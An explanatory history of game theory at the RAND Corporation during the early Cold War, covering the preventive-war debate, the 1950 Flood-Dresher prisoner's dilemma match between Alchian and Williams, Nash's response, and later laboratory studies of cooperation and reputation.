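# Cold War game-theoretic advice and the argument for preventive nuclear war

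## Game theory, RAND and the end of the American nuclear monopoly

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the late 1940s and the 1950s its leading centre was the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by the United States Air Force. In the same years some American strategists and scientists argued that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it could build a nuclear force to match the American one. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser to RAND, was among them. Presidents rejected the idea. People have disagreed ever since about how much game theory had to do with the argument.

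### Games and payoffs

A game in the formal sense has two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a full plan that covers every choice the player may have to make. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player likes an outcome. The outcome can be money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists winning and feeling guilty, so payoffs need not be selfish. A player who would hate to betray a partner has different payoffs from one who cares only about money, so strictly speaking the two are playing different games, even if an experimenter pays them the same.

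For some games, an analyst only needs to know how each player ranks the outcomes. When chance is involved, the sizes of the payoffs matter too, because the analyst multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results to get an expected value. Suppose a government thinks nuclear war is worse than losing an ally. An adviser cannot work out from that ranking alone how large a risk of war the government should run to keep the ally, because the answer also depends on how much worse the government thinks war would be.

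In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player wins exactly what the other loses. For such games von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern recommended the minimax rule, which is to choose the strategy whose worst possible result is best. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a player called Row has three strategies with worst results of 1, 5 and 3, so Row chooses the second and is sure of winning at least 5. Column, who loses whatever Row wins, has three strategies that could lose at most 7, 5 and 10, and also chooses the second. Row wins 5, and neither player could have done better by changing strategy alone. In some games, no pair of fixed strategies is stable in this way. When two people match pennies, each does best to choose at random, and a good poker player bluffs unpredictably for much the same reason.

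A war can leave both sides worse off, so it does not fit the zero-sum pattern well. In a non-zero-sum game the players may have some interests in common and others in conflict, and the most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and make each the same offer. If both keep quiet, both serve short sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves the maximum. If both talk, each serves half the maximum. Call silence "cooperating" and talking "defecting", and the payoffs might look like this, with Row's number first in each cell:

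| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Row's dominant strategy, the choice that gives the better result whatever the other player does, and by symmetry it is Column's as well. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

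Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are not equilibria either, because the other player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game with simultaneous choices has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field in a way that allows for outcomes none of the players intended, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

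A promise to cooperate does not help by itself, because a player still gains by breaking it and the analysis assumes that no court or other power can enforce agreements. That assumption fits two hostile governments fairly well. *Scientists At War*, an American Heritage magazine history of early RAND, applies the dilemma to the arms race, with "build more" in place of talking and "stop building" in place of silence. Each side would be better off if both stopped, but each suspects the other would cheat on a treaty.

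The conclusion depends on the assumed payoffs, though. If each government would rather see both sides stop than be the only one still building, the game is closer to a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. Hunting the deer together is an equilibrium, and so is each hunter catching a hare. A hunter who trusts the partner to go for the deer should do the same. Game theory alone can't determine which of the two games Washington and Moscow were in, since that depends on what each government wanted and feared.

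### Forecasts and advice

In January 1950, the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma, and the pair mostly cooperated. The result was evidence against "both players defect" as a forecast of how people play. It did not settle whether players should defect, because an adviser could still answer that the two colleagues had made a mistake by cooperating.

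The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both uses as legitimate but controversial. Experiments of this sort later gave rise to behavioural game theory, which borrows from psychology. The economist Eric van Damme described its question as "how do humans play?" An adviser has to consider that question too. In a stag hunt, for example, whether to go for the deer depends on what the other hunter will do, so the adviser needs a reliable forecast. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the adviser can do without one because each player has a dominant strategy, which is the best choice whatever the other does. This must have appealed to anyone giving advice about an enemy whose mind was hard to read. If the game is repeated, the adviser needs a forecast again, since one player's move today may change the other's tomorrow.

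### What the Air Force bought

RAND grew out of General Henry "Hap" Arnold's worry that his scientists would go back to universities and industry after the Second World War, in which he commanded the Army Air Forces. According to American Heritage, he had thirty million dollars left over from his wartime research budget and pledged ten million to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. RAND's *Our History* describes the aim as "a science of war". The group was at work by March 1946. Its contract, which the historian David Hounshell quotes in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997), required it to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses".

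Managers at Douglas soon feared that the arrangement would cost them aircraft orders, and in May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. An interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan that the foundation guaranteed gave RAND a million dollars to operate on, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force remained the principal funder until 1962, although the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear weapons research, eventually paid most of the cost of RAND's nuclear physicists. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to tighten control over RAND in 1962, its president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down, and the Air Force gave way.

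Engineers took most of the early money. In the first half of 1949 the Missiles Department alone had 29 per cent of the research budget, as much as Mathematics (12), Social Science (11) and Economics (6) put together. These three smaller departments grew out of a section that was meant to work out the "military worth" of a weapon or tactic, if possible as a number. American Heritage credits John Williams, the head of mathematics, with bringing in social scientists and economists, because game theory needed payoffs and the mathematicians knew little about what nations valued. However, Hounshell found no direct evidence that Williams had to insist on including them, and the record suggests to him that the section had social scientists from the outset.

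The mathematicians promised the Air Force a best plan. Edwin Paxson led a study that compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find which would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union. It recommended large numbers of cheap bombers of the Second World War type. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a much better aircraft, hated it. The study also took no account of how little fissile material the United States had for bombs. RAND's researchers came to use the term "specification problem" for the need to decide what a plan should be best at before computing the best plan.

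Game theory at first seemed well suited to RAND's work on nuclear war. An all-out nuclear exchange between two enemies resembled a two-person, zero-sum game played once, and RAND hired or consulted many of the people who built the field, including Nash. The resemblance weakened as the analysts added realistic detail. They could not usefully model a conflict that had many moves and a changing number of players, some of whom might learn or behave irrationally, and in which both sides could lose. Charles Hitch, who headed the economists, said that game theory had been "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. Hitch ran a rival department, but Hounshell's account of the technical difficulties supports his judgment.

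Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician trained in philosophy, asked the young economist Kenneth Arrow how the United States or the Soviet Union could have a utility function, the economist's term for a set of payoffs, when neither was a person. Arrow thought the answer would be easy and began to write it up. The work became *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), a classic on how hard it is to derive one consistent ranking from the rankings of many people. Analysts who list the United States as a single player in a payoff matrix assume that the country has such a ranking.

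Hitch's economists treated defence as a problem of getting the most out of scarce resources and took on questions small enough to solve, an approach Hitch called "suboptimization". The Air Force received RAND's narrower studies, on where to base bombers or whether missiles were worth more than aircraft, far better than its earlier, grander ones.

The political specialists offered knowledge of the enemy. Their best-known work was *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), in which Nathan Leites drew from the writings of Lenin and Stalin the rules he believed Soviet leaders followed. One rule was that the Party must occupy any ground nobody holds, because the enemy will otherwise take it. Leites inferred these rules from doctrine, not from observing the Politburo make decisions. RAND's staff still admired the book, and an analyst who used it to estimate Soviet payoffs would have assigned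 the Soviets a very low payoff for restraint.

### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A plan for bombing the Soviet Union did not settle when to use it. Military writers distinguish preemptive attack from preventive war. A government makes a preemptive attack when it believes the enemy is about to strike. It begins a preventive war when it expects a later war and thinks the terms will be worse then. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, distinguishes them by motive. In a preemptive attack, a state wants to strike first rather than second, while in a preventive war it wants to fight sooner rather than later.

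Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and nearly the only clear one in a century. Preventive attacks are more common. Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was one. Preventive thinking also helped cause the First World War, because German leaders in 1914 believed Russia would soon be too strong to beat, though they overestimated how fast it was growing. International law generally accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one.

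Preemption and preventive war both look more attractive the more certain an enemy attack seems and the greater the advantage of striking first. A leader considering preemption has to judge existing forces and whether the enemy intends to use them in the coming days. An advocate of preventive war has to predict what an adversary will be able and want to do years later, though much may happen in those years to avert the war. The American government blurred the distinction in 2002, when its National Security Strategy used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were still forming. In the older, stricter sense of the terms, the proposals of the late 1940s and early 1950s to attack the Soviet Union before it grew stronger called for preventive war.

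### From the first Soviet bomb to Cuba

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern publish *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |
| January 1950 | Flood and Dresher run their experiment at RAND. |
| 1950 | The Korean War begins, and the Truman administration decides to develop the hydrogen bomb. |
| 1951–1952 | A RAND team works out what hydrogen bombs would do to cities and armies. |
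| 1962 | The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba. |

The 1944 book on game theory had influence well beyond mathematics. In *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, Roth (1993) traces a wave of laboratory experiments on how people make choices to the book. The RAND experiment was among the first on games. Until 1949 these experiments had little to do with the bomb. The Soviet atomic test came years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted, and Paxson's team finished its bombing study in the anxious days after the news. During the American monopoly, the Soviet Union could not respond to an atomic attack with atomic weapons of its own. Its first test did not immediately give it a large arsenal, but anyone who thought war was inevitable could now see that the American advantage was ending.

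Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, made the consequences of being wrong worse. In December 1951 the physicist Ernst Plesset began a secret RAND study with Hitch, the missile specialist James Lipp and the strategist Bernard Brodie. The Nagasaki bomb had released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, and they were considering bombs of up to 20 million tons. They laid scaled circles of damage over maps. According to American Heritage, they calculated that fifty-five of the largest bombs would wipe out the fifty biggest Soviet cities and kill thirty-five million people, even if the inhabitants had wartime-style shelters. When Hitch and Brodie chose targets to destroy industry and spare civilians, they found that ten or eleven million people would still have died. Lipp, whose task was to estimate deaths on a European battlefield, left the project after three weeks.

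Brodie concluded that an exchange of hydrogen bombs would be national suicide and that no national aim could justify it. He, Hitch and Plesset nevertheless agreed that the United States had to build the bomb because the Soviet Union probably could. In March 1952 Plesset took the findings to the secretaries of defense and state.

By the time of the Cuban crisis ten years later, both countries had hydrogen bombs. *Striking First* classifies the crisis as a case where attacking looked far worse than the status quo, so even slight doubt that the enemy would attack could be reason enough to try to avoid war.

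## The RAND experiments of 1950 to 1954

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher wanted to find out whether people who played a game repeatedly would learn to play its Nash equilibrium. Roth explains that they deliberately chose a game in which the equilibrium paid much less than cooperation, and they expected the theory to have trouble with it. Two colleagues then played the game a hundred times in a row and could tell each other only which choice they had made.

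Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also worked at RAND, chose the rows. John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department and a supporter of preventive war against the Soviet Union, chose the columns. William Poundstone recounted their match in his book *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992), as Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) notes. *Fairness vs Goodness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, matches each man to his side of the game. These were the payoffs in pennies, with Alchian's first:

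| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Each player makes more by defecting, whatever the other does: at least half a penny more for Alchian and at least a penny more for Williams. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematician Albert Tucker later made up the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford.

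If both men had defected in every round, as the equilibrium requires, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. Constant cooperation would have earned Alchian 50 cents and Williams a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. Their combined $1.05 was 55 cents more than constant defection would have paid them, a little over half of the extra dollar they could have gained by always cooperating.

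Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. With the earnings, these totals are enough to work out how often each combination of choices came up. Let *m* be the number of rounds in which both cooperated. Alchian then cooperated alone in 68 − *m* rounds, losing a penny each time, and Williams cooperated alone in 78 − *m* rounds, in each of which Alchian won a penny. Alchian's earnings in pennies were therefore

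½*m* − (68 − *m*) + (78 − *m*) = ½*m* + 10.

He earned 40, so *m* is 60, and the other numbers follow:

| Choices | Rounds | Alchian's cents | Williams's cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Alchian defected | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Only Williams defected | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **65** |

The calculation did not use Williams's earnings, yet the table still gives the right figure for them, which is some evidence that the published totals are correct.

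### The quarrel over a fair share

Both players wrote a comment on each move. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw early on that they could do better and started to cooperate. After about ten rounds they were both cooperating, but cooperation kept breaking down. Alchian resented earning half as much as Williams, complaining that "He won't share," and defected every so often. Williams usually answered by defecting in the next round. He wrote "The stinker" after one of Alchian's defections, and elsewhere called him crazy and resolved to "teach him the hard way".

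Late in the game, both men cooperated in all 16 rounds from 83 to 98. The other 44 of their 60 rounds of mutual cooperation came in the first 82 rounds.

*Fairness vs Goodness* treats the quarrel as a clash between two aims. Alchian thought cooperation should leave both players with roughly equal totals. Williams wanted both to cooperate every time, since that produced the most money overall, and he punished Alchian when he didn't. The essay sides with Williams. One of its readers suggested that Alchian could instead defect once after every four rounds of mutual cooperation. The four rounds would give Alchian 2 cents and Williams 4, and Alchian's defection in the fifth would bring both to 3. Over a hundred rounds, each man would have made 60 cents.

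Alchian defected alone 18 times, close to the 20 that this compromise needs, but Williams did not accept this. The players could communicate only through their choices, so Williams could not tell a defection meant to equalize their winnings from one meant to take advantage of him. Compared with constant cooperation, Alchian gained 9 cents from his solitary defections, lost 12 from Williams's and lost another 7 when both defected. He ended up 10 cents worse off and Williams 35 cents worse off, which narrowed the gap between them from 50 cents to 25.

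*Cooperation and fairness* (De Herdt, 2003) re-examines the record of the match and concludes that Alchian's talk of fairness was much more than an excuse for free riding. If this is right, the penny payoffs did not fully reflect what Alchian wanted, and the two men were not quite playing the game that Flood and Dresher had written down. A failure of the equilibrium prediction could then mean that the players didn't reason as the theory assumes, or that they reasoned well about different payoffs.

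The small stakes in Flood and Dresher's match make its results harder to interpret. A player may give up ten cents to make a point to a colleague when he would not give up a month's salary. Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, who ran bargaining experiments at the end of the 1950s, suspected that their subjects neglected the last bit of profit because it was too small to be worth more haggling. They raised the cost of missing the most profitable quantity, and Roth reports that the results then clustered more tightly around it. Flood and Dresher did not test whether larger stakes changed how their subjects played.

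### Reasoning back from the last round

Both players knew that the game would end after round 100, so they could use backward induction, which means solving a game by starting at the last move and reasoning back to the first.

Neither player can reward or punish the other after round 100, so only that round's payoff matters. Defection pays each player more whatever the other does, so both defect. Alchian gets nothing and Williams gets half a penny.

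If both players can see that they will defect in round 100 regardless, nothing they do in round 99 can change that. Alchian's earnings over the two rounds are whatever he makes in round 99 plus 0, and Williams's are whatever he makes in round 99 plus ½. Adding a fixed amount to every option doesn't change which option is best, so both defect in round 99 too. The same holds for every earlier round: if both players will defect in all later rounds whatever happens now, they should defect now. After ninety-nine of these steps the argument reaches round 1, and the players have no reason to cooperate in any round.

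The argument requires a lot of trust in the other player's reasoning. In round 100 Alchian only has to see what is best for himself. In round 99 he also has to believe that Williams will defect in round 100 whatever happens. In round 98 he has to believe that Williams believes the same of him, and each earlier round adds another layer of belief.

Threats of punishment cannot sustain cooperation in the hundred-round game. Any plan that includes cooperation has a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could make at least half a penny more by defecting. The other player would already be defecting in every later round, so he would have no cooperation left to withdraw as punishment. Every Nash equilibrium therefore leads to defection in every round.

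According to Stanford University's account, Alchian and Williams both saw that they could safely defect in round 100. Alchian worried that Williams would defect before him, and he defected in round 99. In that account, both men defected in round 100, but a reader of *Fairness vs Goodness* who discussed the log wrote that Williams cooperated even then. In either case, thinking about the ending affected only the last two rounds, although in theory it should have ended cooperation in all hundred.

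Alchian and Williams earned more than they would have if they had both applied backward induction to every round. Suppose Williams had decided to cooperate until Alchian defected and to defect from then on. An adviser who relied on backward induction would have told Alchian to defect at once, which would have earned him one cent in round 1 and nothing afterwards. By cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, he would have earned 50½ cents. The adviser's recommendation is correct if Williams also reasons by backward induction, but against this strategy it would have lost Alchian 49½ cents.

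### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher sent their results to John Nash, and Flood printed his reply in the report. Nash thought the experiment was flawed as a test of his equilibrium because it was "one large multimove game". He wrote that an experimenter could treat repeated rounds of a zero-sum game as separate games, but that in this experiment each round influenced the next.

Nash agreed that the only true equilibrium was still for both to defect every time. But he also described another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. He called these "very nearly at equilibrium" in the hundred-round game. If both players follow them, Alchian makes 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian can gain at most an extra half cent by deviating, which he does by defecting in round 100, and Williams can gain one cent in the same way.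 Nash added that nobody could reason the "Hangman's Paradox" through a hundred rounds, referring to a puzzle about a prisoner who expects a surprise execution and rules out one day after another, starting from the last. He expected players to cooperate for most of the game, test each other now and then, and become more aggressive near the end.

Nash went on to say that these strategies would form a real equilibrium if the players did not know when the game would stop. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability *p*. If both always cooperate, Alchian can expect

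½ + ½*p* + ½*p*² + … = ½ / (1 − *p*).

If he defects now, he makes 1 penny and then nothing, because Williams will defect for the rest of the game. Cooperating is at least as good when ½ / (1 − *p*) ≥ 1, which means *p* must be at least ½.

Williams is more tempted. He makes 2 pennies by defecting now and can still expect half a penny in each later round. So he should cooperate if

1 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 2 + ½*p* / (1 − *p*).

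Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 1 ≥ 2 − 1½*p*, so *p* must be at least ⅔. Defecting later does not change this, because the players face the same choice in every round as long as both have cooperated.

Both conditions hold when *p* is at least ⅔. At exactly ⅔, the game lasts three rounds on average. Players who never know which round is the last can therefore sustain cooperation even in a game this short, although they could not do so in a hundred-round game with an announced end. If *p* is 0.99, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average. Alchian then expects 50 cents from cooperating and 1 cent from defecting at once, while Williams expects a dollar from cooperating and 51½ cents from defecting at once.

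The threat in these strategies is also believable. Once one player has defected, each expects the other to defect from then on, so each does best by defecting too. This makes the pair of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, an equilibrium in which carrying out any threat would be in the player's interest if the situation arose.

Economists now call Nash's strategy the grim trigger. It shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that players will cooperate. Constant defection is also an equilibrium of the open-ended game if each player expects the other always to defect. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that in later experiments many people defected every time, even though the game was likely enough to continue for cooperation to be an equilibrium. An adviser who has established that *p* is above ⅔ still has to judge whether the other player expects cooperation or constant defection.

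Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments and said they would not change their interpretation. They took the result as evidence that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They were right that the equilibrium did not predict the play, since Nash granted that the long game had the same equilibrium and the players had come nowhere near it. But if Nash was right that the hundred rounds were one game, Flood and Dresher had only one observation.

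A single match can disprove the claim that intelligent people always play the equilibrium, but it can't show how common cooperation is and does little to explain it. Alchian and Williams were colleagues who presumably expected to deal with each other again, so either may have cared about more than the pennies. Their notes support several explanations, including fear of retaliation and a sense of fairness. Flood and Dresher had also picked a game that was an especially hard test of the theory, so even repeated failures in it wouldn't show how well the equilibrium predicts behaviour in other games. Roth writes that experimenters have since often repeated the main result, with players doing much better than the equilibrium but falling well short of full cooperation.

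Nash suggested separating the explanations by rotating players among opponents and telling nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. Players could then not reward or punish a partner, and Nash expected very different results. If people still cooperated, fear of retaliation could not be the reason.

The economist Barkley Rosser wrote, in a comment that Econlib (2013) reprinted, that the match upset Nash so much that he "reportedly" gave up game theory. In Rosser's version, Nash was visiting RAND and could not bear that the subjects failed to "just defect all the time". Rosser gives no source, and Nash's own comments do not fit the story well. Nash was struck by how inefficient the two players had been in collecting the rewards and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." His complaint was that they had cooperated too little. He was also still running experiments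 on games at RAND in 1952.

### Cars, parcels and coalitions

Flood and Dresher thought that a "split the difference" principle would describe such games better than the equilibrium did. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood 1958) reported six experiments and analyses, and applied the principle to ordinary bargains such as the sale of a used car. If the seller would accept $500 and the buyer would pay $700, any price in between is better for both than no sale, and the usual theory does not determine the price. Splitting the difference gives $600. Flood found that the principle worked satisfactorily in his experiments.

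If Alchian and Williams had always defected, they would have made 0 and 50 cents respectively. If they had always cooperated, they would have made 50 cents and a dollar. Each man gains 50 cents from cooperating, so constant cooperation already splits the difference. By this standard, Williams was offering a fair deal all along, and Alchian, who compared their totals instead of their gains, was asking for more than his share. Their actual earnings do not fit the principle, since Alchian ended 40 cents above the equilibrium and Williams only 15.

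In another of Flood's experiments, people who played the same game repeatedly tended to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one, if one existed. Alchian and Williams did much the same: they sometimes defected early on, then looked for higher payoffs. Flood also found that bargainers made poor choices when they had trouble judging what an outcome was worth to them. He worked out a fair way to divide five parcels of goods among five people who valued them differently, and considered what would happen if some of the people formed a coalition.

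Flood also studied how players learn. In *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* (1954), he applied a mathematical model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had developed to describe rats in learning experiments to people trying to improve their strategy during a game. In a companion paper, *The Influence of Environmental Non-Stationarity in a Sequential Decision-Making Experiment* (1954), he studied people who believed that their situation was changing when it was constant. They spent more of their time trying the poorer options. These were pilot experiments, but they suggest another reason why players might stray from a profitable routine. Anyone playing against another person has grounds to think that the situation may change, and may keep checking whether it has.

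In 1952 the University of Michigan and the Ford Foundation, which had helped set up RAND as an independent body, sponsored a conference in Santa Monica on the design of experiments about decisions. Nash and the mathematicians Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering presented a paper there on games with several players. Players in these games can form coalitions, so a theory has to predict who will join whom and how they will divide the winnings.

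Open negotiation allowed too many possibilities for any theory to handle, so the four mathematicians restricted it in some of the games. Players did not know who their opponents were, and could only make, accept, decline or counter a bid in a few set ways. Each player received money in proportion to the points he won. The results gave mixed support to the theories, and the paper ended with advice on designing experiments that would be easier to interpret.

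The mathematicians recommended against keeping the same players together, because they tended to treat a series of games as a single, more complicated game. Nash had raised the same objection to Flood and Dresher. The mathematicians also recommended games that treated the players unequally. In symmetric games the players often agreed to share equally, and the mathematicians wanted games with "no obviously fair method" of settling matters. Roth takes this to mean that when a situation seems to call for fairness, the wish to be fair can outweigh the money an experimenter offers.

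The payoffs in Flood and Dresher's game were already unequal, but the players still cared about fairness. Alchian and Williams had two plausible ideas of a fair result, equal totals and constant cooperation, and spent much of the match fighting over which to adopt. Unequal payoffs remove the obvious agreement, but players may still care about fairness and disagree about what it requires.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained equal shares differently. He thought that players often just need to settle on the same outcome, and that they pick one that stands out. In 1957 he reported asking people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner without communicating. Each wrote down a claim, and neither would get anything if the claims came to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Fairness could explain that result, so he tried a problem in which it could hardly be the reason. Three players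 held the letters A, B and C, and each had to write the letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order was the worst for C, yet 14 of 16 people holding C chose it, as did 9 of 12 holding A and 10 of 12 holding B. The money was hypothetical, and Schelling called his sample unscientific. Still, the answers suggest that players may sometimes choose an equal split as much because it is obvious as because it is fair.

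If the RAND experiments put anyone off game theory, it was probably Milnor. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes the Nash biography *A Beautiful Mind*, which says the designers of the 1952 games doubted afterwards that the theory could predict much. Milnor remained a RAND consultant for another decade but lost interest in mathematical models of social life. He later wrote that how the theory put numbers on preferences was "quite reasonable as a normative theory" but might not be realistic as a description of people. That leaves some room for using the theory to give advice. But he also thought that no simple mathematical theory could fully explain a competitive situation, because the players' psychology and interactions may be crucial, and an adviser has to know about these too.

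### Early results in favour of the equilibrium

Some experiments over the next few years gave the opposite result. *Some Experimental Non-Zero Sum Games with Lack of Information About the Rules* describes six simple games that a class of Yale seniors played. The experimenter compared the students' choices with four theories of how such games should come out, and the results seemed to favour the equilibrium in which each player acts alone.

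The students' limited knowledge of the rules may be part of the reason. It is hard to cooperate with someone, or to punish them for not cooperating, without a clear idea of how each choice affects them. Siegel and Fouraker's bargaining experiments support this idea. They compared pairs in which each person knew only his own profits with pairs in which one or both knew both sides' profits. The more the bargainers knew, the more often they settled on the quantity that maximised their joint profit, and the more often they agreed on a price that gave them equal profits. Alchian and Williams seem to have understood each other's payoffs well enough to argue about them, so their match was a favourable setting for cooperation in this respect.

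Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also gave conflicting results. In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a RAND paper, Lave (1960) discussed recent experiments that had found little cooperation and led to the conclusion that the conjecture was unsubstantiated. His own experiments had found more cooperation, enough in his view to make a case for Luce and Raiffa. He attributed the conflict mainly to differences in how the experimenters had run the games, which he traced to the different interests of economists and psychologists.

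## What sustains cooperation in the laboratory, and what advice does to it

Lave's explanation of the conflicting results left open why anyone cooperates at all. A player may care about the other player or about behaving decently, or may hope that the other will return the favour in later rounds. Some players may not have worked out the backward induction. Others may have worked it out but doubt that their opponent has, or that the opponent will act on it.

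A player who cares about the other player should cooperate even with a stranger in a single meeting, and in the last round of a long game. Experience may teach this player that others don't deserve kindness, but an explanation of the equilibrium should change little, because the player wants something that the printed payoffs leave out. A player who cooperates only in the hope of reciprocity should stop in the last round. If both players know when the game ends, backward induction implies that nobody will reciprocate in earlier rounds either, so a player can keep hoping only by missing that argument or by thinking that the opponent might miss it.

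Failure to reason back from the end should fade as players gain experience, and it is the only cause of cooperation that a clear explanation ought to remove at once. Doubt about the opponent is harder to remove. If an adviser explains the equilibrium to one player in private, that player still does not know what the other will do. Experience reduces this doubt only if opponents defect earlier and earlier.

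### Strangers who meet once

A game with no later rounds is a natural test of concern for others. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, had 40 University of Iowa students each play 20 such games, with a different anonymous opponent each time. They arranged the pairings so that no choice could influence a later opponent, even through a chain of other players, and explained this to the students. Each player got 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the cooperator got nothing. Each point raised a player's chance of winning a dollar by one in a thousand.

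The students cooperated 38 per cent of the time in the first ten games and 22 per cent in the last ten. This drop with experience suggests that some of the cooperation came from confusion. To explain the rest, Cooper and colleagues classified students as altruists if they cooperated in more than half of the last ten games. Five students, or 12.5 per cent, met that standard, and only one of them cooperated every time. The model treats the cooperative choices of the 34 "egoists" as mistakes, although 20 of them cooperated at least once. It fits the totals well, but many of those choices may have come from half-hearted goodwill.

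In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) found close to zero cooperation in their one-shot sessions. So although people probably do care about an anonymous stranger, that concern does not reliably produce much cooperation among those who have practised the game.

Cooper and colleagues also had 30 students play ten one-shot games for practice, then play the same game for ten rounds against one opponent and ten more against another. The students cooperated 52 per cent of the time with the first opponent and 57 per cent with the second, more than twice the rate of the experienced one-shot players. In the final round against each opponent, however, they cooperated in only 14 of 60 choices (23 per cent). This was almost exactly the one-shot rate, as one would expect if the final round is in effect a one-shot game, so most of the extra cooperation depended on there being rounds to come.

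Friedman and Oprea varied how quickly players could respond to each other. In games that ran continuously for 60 seconds, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90 per cent in most cases. When they divided the game into eight periods, cooperation fell to less than half of that. With one-second periods, it was close to the continuous level. If the other player can respond within a second, a defector gains only a second's worth of extra profit. Concern for the other player should not depend on response speed, so the difference suggests that reciprocity sustained cooperation, even though everyone knew when the game would end.

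### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that self-interested players who understood backward induction could still have good reason to cooperate if one of them had a slight doubt about what sort of player the other was.

Take the Iowa payoffs and a game of only two rounds. Each player thinks there is a probability *r* that the other is a conditional cooperator, someone who starts by cooperating and continues only if the opponent has cooperated too. Everyone else is self-regarding and will defect in round 2. Suppose that self-regarding players nevertheless cooperate in round 1. One who does so gets 800, and in round 2 gets 1,000 by defecting against a conditional cooperator or 350 against anyone else:

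800 + 1,000*r* + 350(1 − *r*) = 1,150 + 650*r*.

A player who defects in round 1 gets 1,000 but reveals what kind of player they are, so both players defect in round 2 and that player's total is 1,350. Cooperating in round 1 is at least as good when *r* is at least 200/650, or about 31 per cent.

A 31 per cent initial belief that an opponent is a conditional cooperator is substantial, but a longer game needs much less. Cooper and colleagues set out equations for an equilibrium in which self-regarding players randomise between cooperating and defecting. For ten rounds of their game, the equations give about two-thirds cooperation in round 1 from an initial belief of only 0.6 per cent. In each round, some self-regarding players defect and reveal themselves, so an opponent who has cooperated throughout becomes more likely to be a conditional cooperator. The belief about such an opponent reaches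 about 4 per cent by round 5 and 31 per cent by round 9, when two rounds are left, though in most pairs at least one player has defected well before then.

Kreps and colleagues proved a stronger result for a game in which one player, Row, might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. The opponent, Column, does not know whether Row is committed. If Row ever reveals that he is not, backward induction applies and both players defect from then on. A self-regarding Row who defects first therefore loses all the benefit of Column's doubt. With enough rounds left, that loss is greater than the gain from one defection, so Row imitates tit-for-tat. Because Row will act like a tit-for-tat player for a long time either way, Column does best to cooperate.

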